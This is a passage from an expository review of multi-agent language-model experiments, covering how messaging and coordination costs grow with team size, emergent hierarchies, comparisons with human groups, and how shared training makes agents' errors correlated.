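Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how messaging grows with team size in 1,902 programming runs by teams of up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. As teams got larger, the number of direct messages at first rose almost in proportion to the square of team size, as the number of pairs does. Most of this growth came from a single round of introductions, and it levelled off in the largest teams, where agents increasingly sent one message to everybody. On one task, teams of eight produced about 42 per cent less text when they used shared files instead of messages, but on another task shared files added to the work.

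Naming a coordinator did not reliably help. Only the coordinator's own instructions mentioned the role, so the other agents had no particular reason to defer to it. Discussion also did not always settle who was responsible for what. In one set of ten runs, eight agents each programmed one step of a calculation. They discussed whether to round at every step or only at the end but never agreed, and all ten runs failed.

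Zarov and colleagues' organizations became more hierarchical with training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as leads rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. Other specialists read a lead's work record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead was usually the team's main builder rather than a manager who passed on reports.

This structure limited the time agents spent on coordination. A chief executive and one specialist spent 12 per cent of their working time on it, and a team of nine spent 30 per cent. If the time grew in proportion to the number of colleagues each agent dealt with, the team of nine would spend 96 per cent if everyone dealt with everyone else, and an average of about 21 per cent if each agent dealt only with its superior and its subordinates.

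Scalar stress in human groups also starts from the number of possible pairs of members, and both people and agents can reduce the burden with hierarchies and written records. Otherwise the two cases are only weakly alike. The !Kung campers in Johnson's data had disputes, and anyone who lost one had to live with the result. Larger teams of coding agents use more computing and have more delays, but the agents have no families to feed or grudges to remember. A human leader can also use the position to gain wealth or power, whereas a lead agent in these organizations received the same reward as the other agents. The AI results therefore show how the burden of communication grows, but reveal little about how a large group would handle conflicts of interest.

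### Assigned goals and shared training

Researchers set the goals of the agents in these experiments. Vallinder and Hughes told theirs to finish with as many units as possible, and Ashery and colleagues asked for self-interested play. Zarov and colleagues' agents learned much of their division of labour, but the software gave them a chief executive from the start. These experiments can show how well agents pursue the goals they are given, but not which goals they would develop if they worked together for years.

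The agents also lose very little when they fail. When Vallinder and Hughes removed an agent, only a one-sentence strategy and a short record of play disappeared, and the model was unchanged. Even the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents worked are brief compared with the decades that passed before Oneida's members quarreled over who should succeed Noyes.

Shared training can make agents agree without giving them a common interest. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. A standard formula in statistics shows how large the difference can be. If the errors of any two of *N* agents have a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

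*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

When the correlation between agents is one half, 100 agents provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. If nearly all of them agreed, it would look impressive but would mostly reflect what they had all learned from the same text.

A related criticism of the naming game is that models may have read about such experiments during training. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they deliberately chose a standard experiment to allow comparison with people, and that their groups developed biases even when individual agents had none. Remembering the rules would not obviously produce a preference for M over Q, but it could help explain why the agents converged so quickly.
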